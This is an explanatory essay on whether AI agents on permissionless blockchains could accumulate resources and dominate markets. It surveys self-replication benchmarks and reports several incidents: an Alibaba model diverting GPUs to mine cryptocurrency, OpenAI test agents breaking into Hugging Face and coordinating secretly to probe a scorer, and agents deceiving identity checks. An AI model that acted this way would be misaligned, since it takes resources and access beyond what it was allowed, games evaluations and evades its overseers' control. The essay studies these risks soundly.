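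Agents can check one another only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten agents review a smart contract, and each has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten run on the same model and always fail together, the chance is still 20%. If they are split among three models that fail independently, and agents on the same model still fail together, it is 0.8%. The chance of catching the flaw therefore depends on the number of different models, and extra copies of the same model barely improve it.

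The most advanced agents probably run on a small number of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build agents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Inequality* that only a few large technology firms can afford to train one. A blockchain records which address made a payment but not which model produced the decision, so outsiders can't easily count how many agents share a model.

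Running on the same model doesn't make agents loyal to one another. Two copies with different instructions can bargain hard for different principals, and their tools and memories may differ too. But copies tend to react alike, which makes collusion easier.

According to Drexler, AI systems can collude more easily when they are few and alike, and when some can defect without ruining the scheme. It also helps if they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and if they all know that these conditions hold. He was writing about systems that answer questions and check each other's answers. He argues that a designer can easily prevent collusion among them by choosing many different systems, giving them opposing roles and showing each only what it needs.

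Nobody chooses the participants in an open environment, which may have thousands of sellers. Such large numbers make collusion harder, but several of Drexler's other conditions could favour it. Sellers deal with one another repeatedly, a public ledger shows their payments, and many may run on the same model. A price agreement can also survive a few defectors if the remaining members supply enough of the market. The sellers may not need to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by watching the market.

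Another part of Drexler's analysis makes dispersal look less likely. Self-driving cars pool their experience, so a fleet of a thousand gains experience a thousand times faster than one car and spreads the cost of training over all its members. Drexler says cars that learned only from their own trips couldn't compete. By the same logic, the operator of ten thousand trading agents would learn much faster than a newcomer with one. Drexler also acknowledges that rapid progress based on private tools could open wide gaps between developers and leave one of them with most of the strong capabilities.

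### Power that belongs to the owner

Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes AI as "a resource, not a thing". If that's right, who owns the resource matters a great deal. Sharp and colleagues examine this question as agentic inequality, meaning differences in power, opportunity and results that come from unequal access to agents or unequal agent capabilities. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't measure how large these differences are.

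They separate three sources of inequality. Availability is whether a person or organisation has an agent at all. Access to a language model isn't enough, because building a working agent around it takes expertise. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive disposition may help an agent negotiate a price but would make it bad at customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once, which matters for work that can be split into parallel tasks, such as simulating possible drugs.

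These differences multiply. Suppose a small trader has one agent that finds a dollar's worth of bargains a day, and a large firm has a thousand agents that are each twice as good. The firm could make $2,000 a day while the trader makes $1, if the market has that many bargains. If the market has only $500 worth, most of the firm's agents will be competing with one another.

Sharp and colleagues think a firm with better data could enter a loop in which the data improves its agents, better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data. They also see opposing forces. Falling prices let new firms do things that used to require a large staff. On many tasks, extra computing power may bring smaller and smaller improvements, so a cheap agent could be good enough. They don't settle which forces are stronger.

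An agent's user may not control it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predict that most of the first successful agents will be platform agents. Companies such as Google or Amazon, or firms that hope to replace them, would control these agents and design them to serve the company's interests. The established companies already have the users and the data on how people work. They have also invested billions in AI that they need to earn back, and they can buy or undercut smaller competitors. Users may accept this because a familiar company's agent is convenient. After a few years, an agent would know its user so well that switching to another would mean starting again with a much worse service.

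A platform agent could concentrate power in a market where no one seems dominant. For example, a thousand small firms might buy computing time through one company's shopping agent, each from its own wallet. If the company directs the agent to a seller that pays the company commission, that seller could gain most of the market in a day. The public ledger would show a thousand separate buyers, and the company might not appear on it.

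Kapoor and colleagues instead want people to have agent advocates, which users control and which act only for them. Such an agent could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. For this, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards so that agents from different makers can work together, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. If this worked, it would also make agents more independent of one another, which the argument for competition requires.

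Their prediction is based on how platforms behave on the ordinary internet, where a company can keep outsiders off its own site. But it can't keep a rival's agent off a permissionless blockchain. This lets users leave, though only if they know they need to and are willing to give up the convenience of staying.

### An agent that no owner can recall

Agents are instruments only if somebody can give them new instructions or switch them off. Suppose a developer launches an agent that sells computing time, keeps its private key in protected hardware and pays for its own processors. The developer retains no control over it and later dies. The profits build up in a wallet that no person can open, so no owner gets richer, and the developer's heirs couldn't stop the agent even if a court ordered them to.

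Buterin sees a similar danger. He wants AI to be like "mecha suits for the human mind", which strengthen people and follow their intentions, and he warns against creating self-sustaining intelligent life. He would make users liable for the harm their AI does, to give them a reason to choose the first kind. Since some users are anonymous or have little money, he would consider extending liability to the companies that offer or develop the AI, and even to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. These proposals don't clearly cover the dead developer's agent, which is a paying customer and hasn't taken over anything.

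The agent still depends on people who could stop it. The owners of its processors can turn them off, and if it keeps its money in USDC, the issuer, Circle, can freeze the balance. The agent could avoid Circle by holding another cryptocurrency, and it could keep copies with ten different hosts, so that all ten would have to act to stop it. Somebody would still own every machine, but the hosts didn't choose the agent's goals, earn only rent from it, and may not know what the program does. They have power over the agent only if they find out what it is and are willing to lose a customer.

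The people who expect agents to accumulate power, those who trust in competition and those who look to the owners disagree about five questions:

1. Do AI agents take and keep resources that nobody gave them? If accumulation is the default, some agents should do it without instructions. Drexler's argument implies that agents with limited jobs generally won't, and those who see agents as instruments would expect to find an owner's instructions behind it.
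2. Do small advantages grow into dominance? Free entry should wear them down, while pooled experience and locked-in users should make them larger.
3. Can anyone measure concentration when identities are cheap? A market may look competitive only because one owner has a thousand wallets or because a thousand buyers use the same company's agent.
4. Which limits on accumulation work, and how can agents or their owners evade them? A cap on each agent's share does little if its owner can start another agent, and liability does little if the agent has no owner.
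5. Who could monitor agents and enforce limits without a central authority? Rivals might do it if they are independent enough, and courts might do it if they can find an owner, but an agent that nobody can recall may leave only the companies that host it or issue the money it uses.

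## Do AI agents take and keep resources that nobody gave them?

To become powerful by taking resources without instructions, an agent would have to get money, processors or access beyond what its principal gave it, keep them after the job ended or somebody objected, and use them to get more. It also matters whether the agent was following instructions. If a developer tells an agent to build up a balance and it does, that is evidence about the developer at least as much as about the agent.

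No well-documented agent has both taken and kept resources without being instructed to. Some agents have taken resources that nobody gave them. At least one other agent has held a six-figure balance, but it was following its designers' rules.

### What an agent would need to support itself

A self-sovereign agent, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues define it in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), has four properties:

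- Operational independence: it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its environment changes.

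An ordinary agent today has a sponsor who pays for everything and can shut it down by closing an account. Qu and colleagues expect agents to become independent in stages. An agent might first earn enough to cover its own costs while still running on one host's machine, where the host could switch it off however much money it had. If it could also start copies on other machines, it would survive the loss of any one machine. If it could revise its own strategies and code too, it might survive a change in the market.

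A self-sovereign agent in this sense is assumed to have a goal set by its developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and never to rewrite it. The agent may pursue money only because its developer once told it to, even if the developer has since lost interest.

To pay its own way, the agent needs an expected income that at least covers its running costs over some period:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\geq\;I+T+S+F+W$$

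The left side is the agent's expected revenue. On the right, *I* is the cost of inference (running the language model), *T* of outside tools, *S* of rented servers and storage, *F* of transaction fees, and *W* of work wasted on failed attempts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sharpens satellite images for 20 cents each and expects to sell 1,000 a week, which would bring in $200. Its weekly costs are $180: $90 for inference, $20 for tools, $40 for a server and storage, $5 in transaction fees and $25 for failed attempts. That leaves $20. If a competitor forces the price down to 17 cents, the agent takes in $170 and loses $10 a week. With $100 saved, it could cover that loss for ten weeks.

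An agent that meets the condition can still fail, because the condition is about averages. Suppose the agent is equally likely to sell 2,000 images in a week or none, and its costs are $180 either way. Its expected income is still $200 a week, but if it sells nothing in the first week, its $100 runs out before the week ends. It therefore has a 50% chance of failing in the first week. An agent designed to survive would need reserves even if it had no use for growth.

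*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, argues that an agent on a blockchain never permanently ends when it runs out of money. It stays frozen until somebody tops up its wallet, perhaps decades later. This is plausible for data stored on the blockchain, but if the agent's memory is on rented servers, the hosting company may well delete it when the payments stop.

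Qu and colleagues add a second condition for an agent that copies itself: it must start new copies faster than others can take them down. Suppose that each copy of the image-sharpening agent needs three weeks to save the $60 that another copy costs, and that hosts find and remove a copy after four weeks on average. The population then grows on average. But if copying and removal happen at random, and independently for each copy, a population that starts with one agent still has a 75% chance of dying out (the removal rate divided by the copying rate). If it starts with ten agents, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures understate the chance of dying out, because they assume that every copy finds as many customers as the first.

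Whether the developer profits depends on how the copies hold their money. If every copy has its own wallet, the developer gets nothing and has no control over them. If the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can take the profits, and can empty the wallet to stop the copies from multiplying. Each copy could also keep a private balance and pay part of its surplus to the developer, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because they give someone a reason to build the agent. So the first agents to support themselves would probably still have an owner who profits from them.

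### How close agents are to earning a living

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date. It also leaves out costs, and an agent can lose money on a job it finishes.

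Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by the person who built it. The maker of one cheap model says it costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that cost would have about $32 a week left. The two figures come from different systems, so they show only that breaking even is now conceivable.

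Agents may be too unreliable to earn a steady income. Small mistakes early in a long job tend to grow, and an agent that rewrites its own strategy may get worse at things it used to do well. Qu and colleagues accept this as an explanation for why fully self-sovereign agents don't exist yet. They argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche and doesn't need to be profitable all the time. That's right, but on an open network other agents can enter the same niche, and the profit may not last long enough to cover the agent's losses at other times.

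A self-funding agent could also start taking what it isn't entitled to. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to sustain its revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think that training an agent to respect the law would reduce this risk but not remove it. Hu and Fangting describe a similar drift in agents whose owners have died or lost their keys. Nobody corrects such an agent, and the market keeps rewarding whatever covers its costs, so its behaviour may gradually drift from the goal its owner gave it. They call these agents feral. Both predictions are plausible, but such agents don't yet exist.

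### What would make an agent unstoppable

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an AI agent that nobody can shut down. It may also have a wallet, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release such an agent deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or an agent built to serve customers might escape its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere.

An agent with a rich patron could be unstoppable even if it earned nothing. The image-sharpening agent could make a profit even if its host could still switch it off. Qu and colleagues also use a weaker standard for persistence, requiring only that no single party can easily shut the agent down, so twenty hosts acting together might still be able to.

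An administrator can still stop an AI agent that has a wallet by turning off its server. The wallet lets the agent make payments without a person approving each one, which Allen and colleagues call automation. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, which is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but a wallet doesn't increase either kind.

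### Can agents copy themselves?

Most tests of self-sufficiency have taken place in closed environments and examined one ability at a time. In an early example, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues looked at whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems, a combination they called "autonomous replication and adaptation".

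*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 test tasks in 20 families, divides replication into four parts. An agent has to obtain resources, get a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from where its developer keeps them, start the copy on another computer, and keep it running there. Five leading models of the time succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly, but didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

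Allen and colleagues report that the models could rent cloud computers but had particular trouble with identity verification. In one family of tasks, the agent has to deceive a simple version of the check banks use to establish who their customers are. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers this ability crucial for using ordinary financial services without authorisation.

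This obstacle is lower on a permissionless network. Qu and colleagues point out that some services that run language models already accept cryptocurrency and cloud providers are starting to. An agent with money might also pay a person to hold an account for it, but that person could close the account.

A later test, *SOCK* (2025), has five tasks based on everyday computer utilities and gives each model a single score for its overall ability to replicate. Allen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models made live copies of themselves on the same machine. By 2026, researchers had shown agents breaking into other computers on a test network and copying themselves there, with the success rate rising from near zero to about 80% in a year. The researchers had deliberately made those computers easy to attack, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a well-defended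 company.

In all these tests, researchers told the agents to replicate or to carry out part of the process. A high score shows that an agent could copy itself if told to, which matters a great deal if people are willing to give that instruction. But it doesn't show that an agent hired to sharpen images would copy itself without being told to. The tests also provide little evidence about keeping resources or using them to gain more. *RepliBench* includes tasks about keeping a copy running, but an agent in a closed environment with simulated services doesn't have to pay real bills.

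### What agents did with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. The team gave six agents their own virtual machines, storage and email accounts, and access to a chat server. The agents could run commands, install software and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many of the researchers tried to cause trouble.

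The eleven case studies include uncontrolled resource consumption and the partial takeover of a system. But an agent can consume a lot without acquiring anything. For example, one agent answered the same emails repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. A loop like that uses up processor time and the owner's money.

In another case, an agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. Under pressure to delete an email about the secret, the agent reset its own email setup and lost access to its mail. This was a serious failure of judgement, and it left the agent with fewer resources.

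The agents' software prompted them every 30 minutes and let them schedule tasks for later, so an agent could have worked towards a goal for days. They rarely did so unless the owner directed it, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even after an explicit request to act autonomously. They also needed a lot of human help to open their email accounts.

These agents used up resources but showed little sign of a drive to keep them or get more. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often each kind occurs. More capable models may also make more use of the same opportunities.

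### Resources taken during training and testing

A better example of an agent taking something that nobody gave it comes from the training of ROME, a model from a research group at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on the model, reports that security alarms alerted its developers to unexpected network activity, which they matched to periods when the agent was running code. They concluded that it had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency (doing calculations that a blockchain rewards with new coins). None of its tasks had called for this.

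If the developers are right, the agent took processor time without being told to and used it for something that can earn money. Their account doesn't show that the agent received any coins, held them in a wallet or spent them on more processors. It also relies on their own logs.

The agent's reasons are unclear too. It may have mined because money is useful for many goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. But text about illicit mining is common on the internet, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar pattern without planning to use the proceeds. Evidence that it tried to move coins somewhere safe would have made the first explanation much more likely.

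In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported the following month. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says it didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

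The agents gained access that nobody had given them and used the message board to work together, but METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Gathering information for one test doesn't require a lasting store of money or processors, so the incident is better evidence about coordination than about accumulating resources. It shows that hundreds of agents can act together without a shared treasury or anyone having designed them as a group.

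It also counts against part of Drexler's argument. He expects agents with limited tasks to have little use for extra resources, and these agents had a limited task. But a test that rewards a higher score, like the goal of playing the best possible chess, does not limit what an agent may find useful. A task's limited scope is much less reassuring if the agent can improve its result by going beyond that scope.

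### Agents that had to pay their own way

Spore.fun comes closest to showing what happens when agents have to support themselves on an open network. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, which provides computers with protected hardware, launched it in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) read 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, traced the agents' payments on the blockchain and interviewed the project's core developers.

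Each agent ran on protected hardware and had its own wallet. It issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and promoted it on the social network X. The agent's treasury was supposed to pay for its processors. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent's software created a child agent with the same settings, apart from some random changes. If the coin didn't reach that value by a deadline, for example 14 days, the agent was to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common fund.

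The original agent had thirteen descendants across four generations of two, six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all of them were gone. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin worth $1.1 million on paper.

The Spore.fun agents sought money, and one of them kept a good deal of it. A high coin price also led to more agents. But the designers had written all of this into the rules, including when an agent would reproduce. Spore.fun therefore shows that people can build agents that accumulate resources, but not that agents start doing so without instructions.

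The money also came from speculation. Hu and Rong found that public excitement could affect an agent's early prospects more than anything in its design. If the original agent cost a dollar an hour to run and its balance held its value, $114,072 would keep it running for about 13 years without further income. Its survival to May 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it could earn enough to cover its running costs.

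Others on the open network also harmed the agents. Traders, some of them bots, watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the supply as soon as a coin appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong report that this wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers changed the launch procedure to protect later generations, then changed it again because the first fix also hurt honest buyers. Other people repeated an insult so often that it filled an agent's memory and the agent began to repeat it. A visible balance can attract attackers, and the agents might have done worse without the developers' help.

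Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. After about two weeks of different conversations, Adam's posts rejected human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' separate memories and to chance, and they see no sign of conscious intent. This divergence suggests that copies of one agent won't necessarily keep working towards the same goal, which makes it harder for a large group of copies to act together.

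The developers had a switch that could shut down any of the agents, even though protected hardware kept the agents' keys secret. X limited how often accounts could post, required a phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend any bot it considered manipulative. A suspended agent would have lost its main way of attracting buyers.

Other developers have built agents that need money to keep running. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent memory, internet access and the ability to make payments. They also gave it a budget that works like a metabolism, so staying within its means is part of the agent's task. Such an experiment can show how well an agent manages a budget, but its designers have already given the agent the aim of surviving.

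Some agents may not need to take anything, because people give them money. Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art, asked for funds on social media. Hu and Rong report that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Qu and colleagues regard Terminal of Truths and Spore.fun as partial versions of a self-sovereign agent. They note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, so one change in a platform's rules could end that income.

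## Do small advantages grow into dominance?

The original Spore.fun agent survived and kept a large balance, but it didn't dominate anything. To dominate, an agent has to grow faster than everyone else for a long time. Keeping a lead or getting a better price on a single deal isn't enough.

No experiment has yet shown a language-model agent reinvesting a small lead until it dominated a market. Blockchains did become concentrated, but largely because small participants handed their resources to a few operators. The closest result with agents comes from a simulation in which two sellers each took the whole market for one product, but they did so by avoiding competition with each other.

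### How a share grows

Suppose an agent owns 10% of the processors in the computing market. If its stock and everyone else's both grow by 2% a week, it will still own 10% in ten years.

Now suppose its stock grows by 3% a week while the rest still grows by 2%. The ratio of its stock to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9, and each week it rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02. For the agent to own 90%, the ratio has to reach 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The number of weeks this takes is

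$$t=\frac{\ln 81}{\ln(1.03/1.02)}\approx 450,$$

or almost nine years. If the agent grows by 10% a week against 2% for the rest, it takes about 58 weeks. In both cases the share keeps rising towards 100%, and nothing in the arithmetic stops it.

Other factors would usually limit this growth. Over those 450 weeks, the agent's own stock of processors has to grow roughly 600,000-fold, from $1,000 worth to about $600 million worth, and it would have to find paying customers for all that capacity. Rivals would also have about nine years to copy whatever made it grow faster. If its extra one percentage point of growth halves every year as they catch up, its share levels off at about 19%. The duration of an advantage therefore matters at least as much as its size.

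*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, describes an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over without having to outwit or attack anyone, machines make only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This result is about an imaginary economy, and it requires the mutants to keep growing faster and to stay hard to tell apart from other machines.

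### When everyone's rewards are proportional

Blockchains are a well-studied case in which participants grow at the same average rate. The network pays whoever adds each new block of entries to the ledger. Under proof of stake, participants put up coins, and the network picks a participant at random to add the next block. Someone who put up 30% of the coins has a 30% chance of being picked. The winner's reward is added to its stake, which improves its chances next time.

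*Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (Fanti, Kogan and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the chance of winning a reward is proportional to the coins a participant holds, its share of all coins stays the same on average. Suppose a participant has 30 of 100 coins and the reward is 10 new coins. It has a 30% chance of winning, which would give it 40 of 110 coins, or 36.4%, and a 70% chance of losing, which would leave it with 30 of 110, or 27.3%. The average, weighted by these chances, is exactly 30%, its original share.

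Luck can still spread the outcomes very widely. Fanti and colleagues imagine that Bitcoin, which started with 50 coins and paid 50 more for each block, had used proof of stake, and that cheating and skill played no part. A participant with a third of the first 50 coins would have either two-thirds or a sixth of all coins after one block. Over many blocks, its share would settle at a random level, most likely close to 0 or close to 1. Under the distribution they derive, it would have about a 39% chance of ending up with less than a tenth of the coins and about a 9% chance of ending up with more than nine-tenths.

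The size of the rewards relative to the starting pool makes most of the difference. If a participant starts with a share *v*₀, and the network pays equal rewards over *T* blocks that add up to *R* times the initial pool, the variance of its final share is

$$\text{Var}(v_T)=v_0(1-v_0)\,\frac{R^2}{(T+R)(1+R)}.$$

In the Bitcoin example, *R* is 1,000 after 1,000 blocks, and the standard deviation of the share is about 33 percentage points. If 1,000 smaller rewards together added only 10% to the pool, the standard deviation would be about 0.14 percentage points.

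A network can also start with small rewards and raise them as the pool grows. Fanti and colleagues prove that the shares spread least when every reward is the same fraction of the pool. In the Bitcoin example, such rewards would cut the standard deviation to about 10 points. *Approach to Alleviate Wealth Compounding in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2022) proposes a different change to the reward rule with the same aim.

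Agent markets are small and new, so a few early contracts could randomly shift shares in much the same way. The first agent to dominate one might just be lucky. But the mathematics assumes that nobody joins or leaves, everyone reinvests everything, and everyone follows the rules. In an open market, newcomers can bring money from outside, which dilutes an early winner's share. In simulations where one participant broke the rules by holding back its blocks until the most profitable moment, compounding made this strategy more profitable, and the improved reward rule didn't help.

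Small holders can reduce the effect of luck by pooling their coins and sharing the rewards. Under Fanti and colleagues' formula, a participant with 1% of the coins cuts the variance of its own share by about 99% if it joins a pool that holds 50%. If everyone joined one pool, luck would no longer change anyone's share, but control would be concentrated in one operator, who would add every block.

### Why a network can't easily favour small holders

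A network might try to offset unequal growth by paying small holders more per coin. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether this could work when anyone can join under any number of names.

They measure decentralisation with three numbers. A network is (*m*, *ε*, *δ*)-decentralised if at least *m* participants run their own nodes (the computers that maintain the ledger) and the most powerful of them has at most 1 + *ε* times the power of the one at the *δ*-th percentile. With *m* = 1,000, *ε* = 9 and *δ* = 50, for example, the network must have at least 1,000 participants, and the strongest can have at most ten times the power of the median. Full decentralisation means many participants, all with equal power.

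Kwon and colleagues prove that a network will reach such a state, however unequal it is at the start, if its rewards meet four conditions:

1. At least *m* nodes make a profit.
2. Participants don't gain by handing their resources to one another until fewer than *m* of them run nodes.
3. A participant at or above the *δ*-th percentile doesn't gain by splitting its resources among several nodes.
4. Over time, the power of the richest node comes within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the power of the node at the *δ*-th percentile.

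Suppose the network pays each node in proportion to the square root of its coins. A node with 100 coins then gets ten times as much as a node with one coin, instead of a hundred times as much. The small node grows faster relative to its size and eventually catches up, so the fourth condition holds. But the owner of the 100 coins can split them among 100 nodes with one coin each. Together, these nodes get a hundred times as much as the small node, so the third condition fails.

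To prevent this, the network needs a Sybil cost, which Kwon and colleagues define narrowly as the extra amount that one participant pays to run several nodes, compared with what separate participants would pay to run the same nodes. A registration fee of $5 per node doesn't count, because one owner of 100 nodes would pay $500, the same total as 100 separate owners. Charging the single owner more would require a way to detect that the nodes share an owner, and nobody has found one that works without a trusted party that checks identities.

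The network could instead shrink everyone's reward as the number of nodes rises. Participants would then no longer gain by splitting into more nodes, but they would gain by merging, so the second condition would fail. Without a Sybil cost, only rewards in exact proportion to holdings remove both incentives. Such rewards preserve the gap between rich and poor, apart from the effects of luck.

The last part of the theorem bounds the chance that a poorer participant catches up with the richest by luck. Suppose the participant at the chosen percentile starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and no single reward can increase power by more than a tenth of the richest participant's starting amount. The chance that the two ever become equal is then below about 1 in 100,000. Real gaps can be wider. In one group of Bitcoin miners, the miner at the 15th percentile had less than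 0.0015% of the largest miner's computing power.

The theorem shows that near-equality is very unlikely, but it doesn't show that someone will take over. A network where twenty participants each hold almost 5% and thousands of others share the small remainder would fail the test badly, yet none of the twenty would be in charge. The theorem also covers only the power to add blocks. Kwon and colleagues point out that the rich could instead invest in businesses that use the network, without gaining any special say in running it. They leave out income from outside the network and assume that everyone turns profits into new resources at the same rate.

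They don't discuss AI agents, and the theorem can't be used to predict whether one agent will outgrow another. But it suggests that if one did, this would be hard to correct in a permissionless market. For instance, a discount for small buyers of processor hours would go mostly to large agents that split their money among many wallets.

### How blockchains became concentrated

Older blockchains such as Bitcoin use proof of work, in which participants called miners use computing power to compete for each block. Kwon and colleagues describe a miner's expected profit as its proportional share of the rewards, minus the costs of electricity and running a node. The cost of running a node is fixed and the same for everyone, so larger miners grow faster.

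Suppose a mining machine costs $500 and earns $10 a week after electricity, and a node costs $50 a week to run. A miner with five machines breaks even. One with ten machines makes $50 a week, or 1% of what the machines cost. One with 100 makes $950, or 1.9%, and one with 1,000 makes $9,950, or 1.99%. The miner with 100 machines will grow much faster than the one with ten, but the one with 1,000 has almost no advantage over the one with 100. Fixed costs like these would drive out small miners and leave several large ones, and would do the same among sellers of computing time.

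Small miners can avoid most of the fixed cost by joining a mining pool. They contribute computing power, the operator runs the node, and everyone shares the rewards. This also gives them a steady income instead of rare, large payouts. In 2018, Kwon and colleagues found that four producers made half of Bitcoin's blocks and three made half of Ethereum's.

They also counted block producers in proof-of-stake systems, where pools were less common at the time. In Qtum, which had no pools yet, the 32 most active addresses produced half the blocks. In Tezos and Waves, which both let holders delegate their coins to others, the figures were nine and four. This pattern is consistent with delegation concentrating control, but three systems are too few to establish that, and one owner may have several addresses.

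A pool operator chooses which payments go into the pool's blocks, although it doesn't own its members' machines and members can leave if it treats them badly. A large block producer can delay a rival's payments by leaving them out, and one with more than half the total computing power can reverse payments that have already gone through. An agent whose money moves on that blockchain would be exposed to these delays and reversals however rich it was.

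Some systems tried to guarantee equality by letting coin holders elect a fixed number of block producers, who took equal turns. Kwon and colleagues found that one account had created 16 of GXChain's 21 producers and another had created the other five. In Asch, 80 of the 87 active producers appeared to belong to a single party. They had received their starting money from a few shared addresses and later sent coins to the same place at almost the same time.

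These counts are eight years old, and Ethereum has since switched to proof of stake. Two newer services there could do more than fixed costs to help large companies grow larger. In liquid staking, a company stakes its customers' coins and gives them a tradable token in return. The more exchanges and lenders accept a token, the more useful it is, so new customers have a reason to choose the biggest company. In block building, specialists assemble blocks and bid to have them added to the chain. People have a reason to send transactions to a builder that wins often, and having more transactions to choose from lets that builder bid more.

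An agent directory or a payment facilitator could benefit from the same kind of loop, since buyers and sellers each go where the other is. This is the most plausible route from a small lead to a very large share, because growth strengthens the advantage. The advantage would go to the agent or firm that runs the directory, not to the agents that trade there. The 2018 counts can't confirm that this happens, because each is a snapshot and doesn't show how the leaders reached their positions.

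### Agents that bargain better

Agents differ in skill, which could give some of them the faster growth that the arithmetic requires. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much skill is worth in a negotiation. One agent tried to buy a product as cheaply as possible within a budget, and the other tried to sell it for as much as possible. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

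Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series played both roles against one another and themselves. They bargained over 50 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, with five budgets for each. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the worst. Among Qwen models of six sizes, the larger ones generally got better deals.

Zhu and colleagues then compared uneven matches with a match between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. Weak sellers facing R1 received about 9.5% less on average than R1 did when selling to its copy, and GPT-3.5 received 14% less. Weak buyers facing R1 paid between 1% and 2% more than R1 did. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Some of the products were properties, which raised the average payment to about $1.4 million, so a few expensive sales strongly affect the averages.

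The weaker models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases, and some buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. Mistakes like these could drain an agent's wallet faster than poor bargaining would.

These advantages did not accumulate in the experiment, because every negotiation started afresh and no agent kept its winnings. Outside the experiment, they could compound. Suppose one agent buys processor hours for $1.00 while its rivals pay $1.02, and they all resell them for $1.05 within the week. If they all reinvest everything and can always sell what they have, the first agent's share of the trade grows from 10% to 90% in about 222 weeks.

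But the rivals would have to keep using a worse model for more than four years, even though anyone can rent most of the leading models and the rivals would have an obvious reason to switch. A lasting gap is more likely where the weaker side can't afford the better model. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers with a small model on their phones who negotiate against large merchants with powerful models in the cloud. In that case, the merchant can pay for the better agent because it is already wealthy.

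### Sellers that answer first

An agent can also win business without offering a better deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market where customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor and businesses' agents make them offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the order included everything it had asked for, and it gained more if the order was cheaper.

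Every model tested had a strong bias towards the first offer it received. Responding quickly was an estimated 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. The customers' agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may be less biased towards the first offer.

When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better choices.

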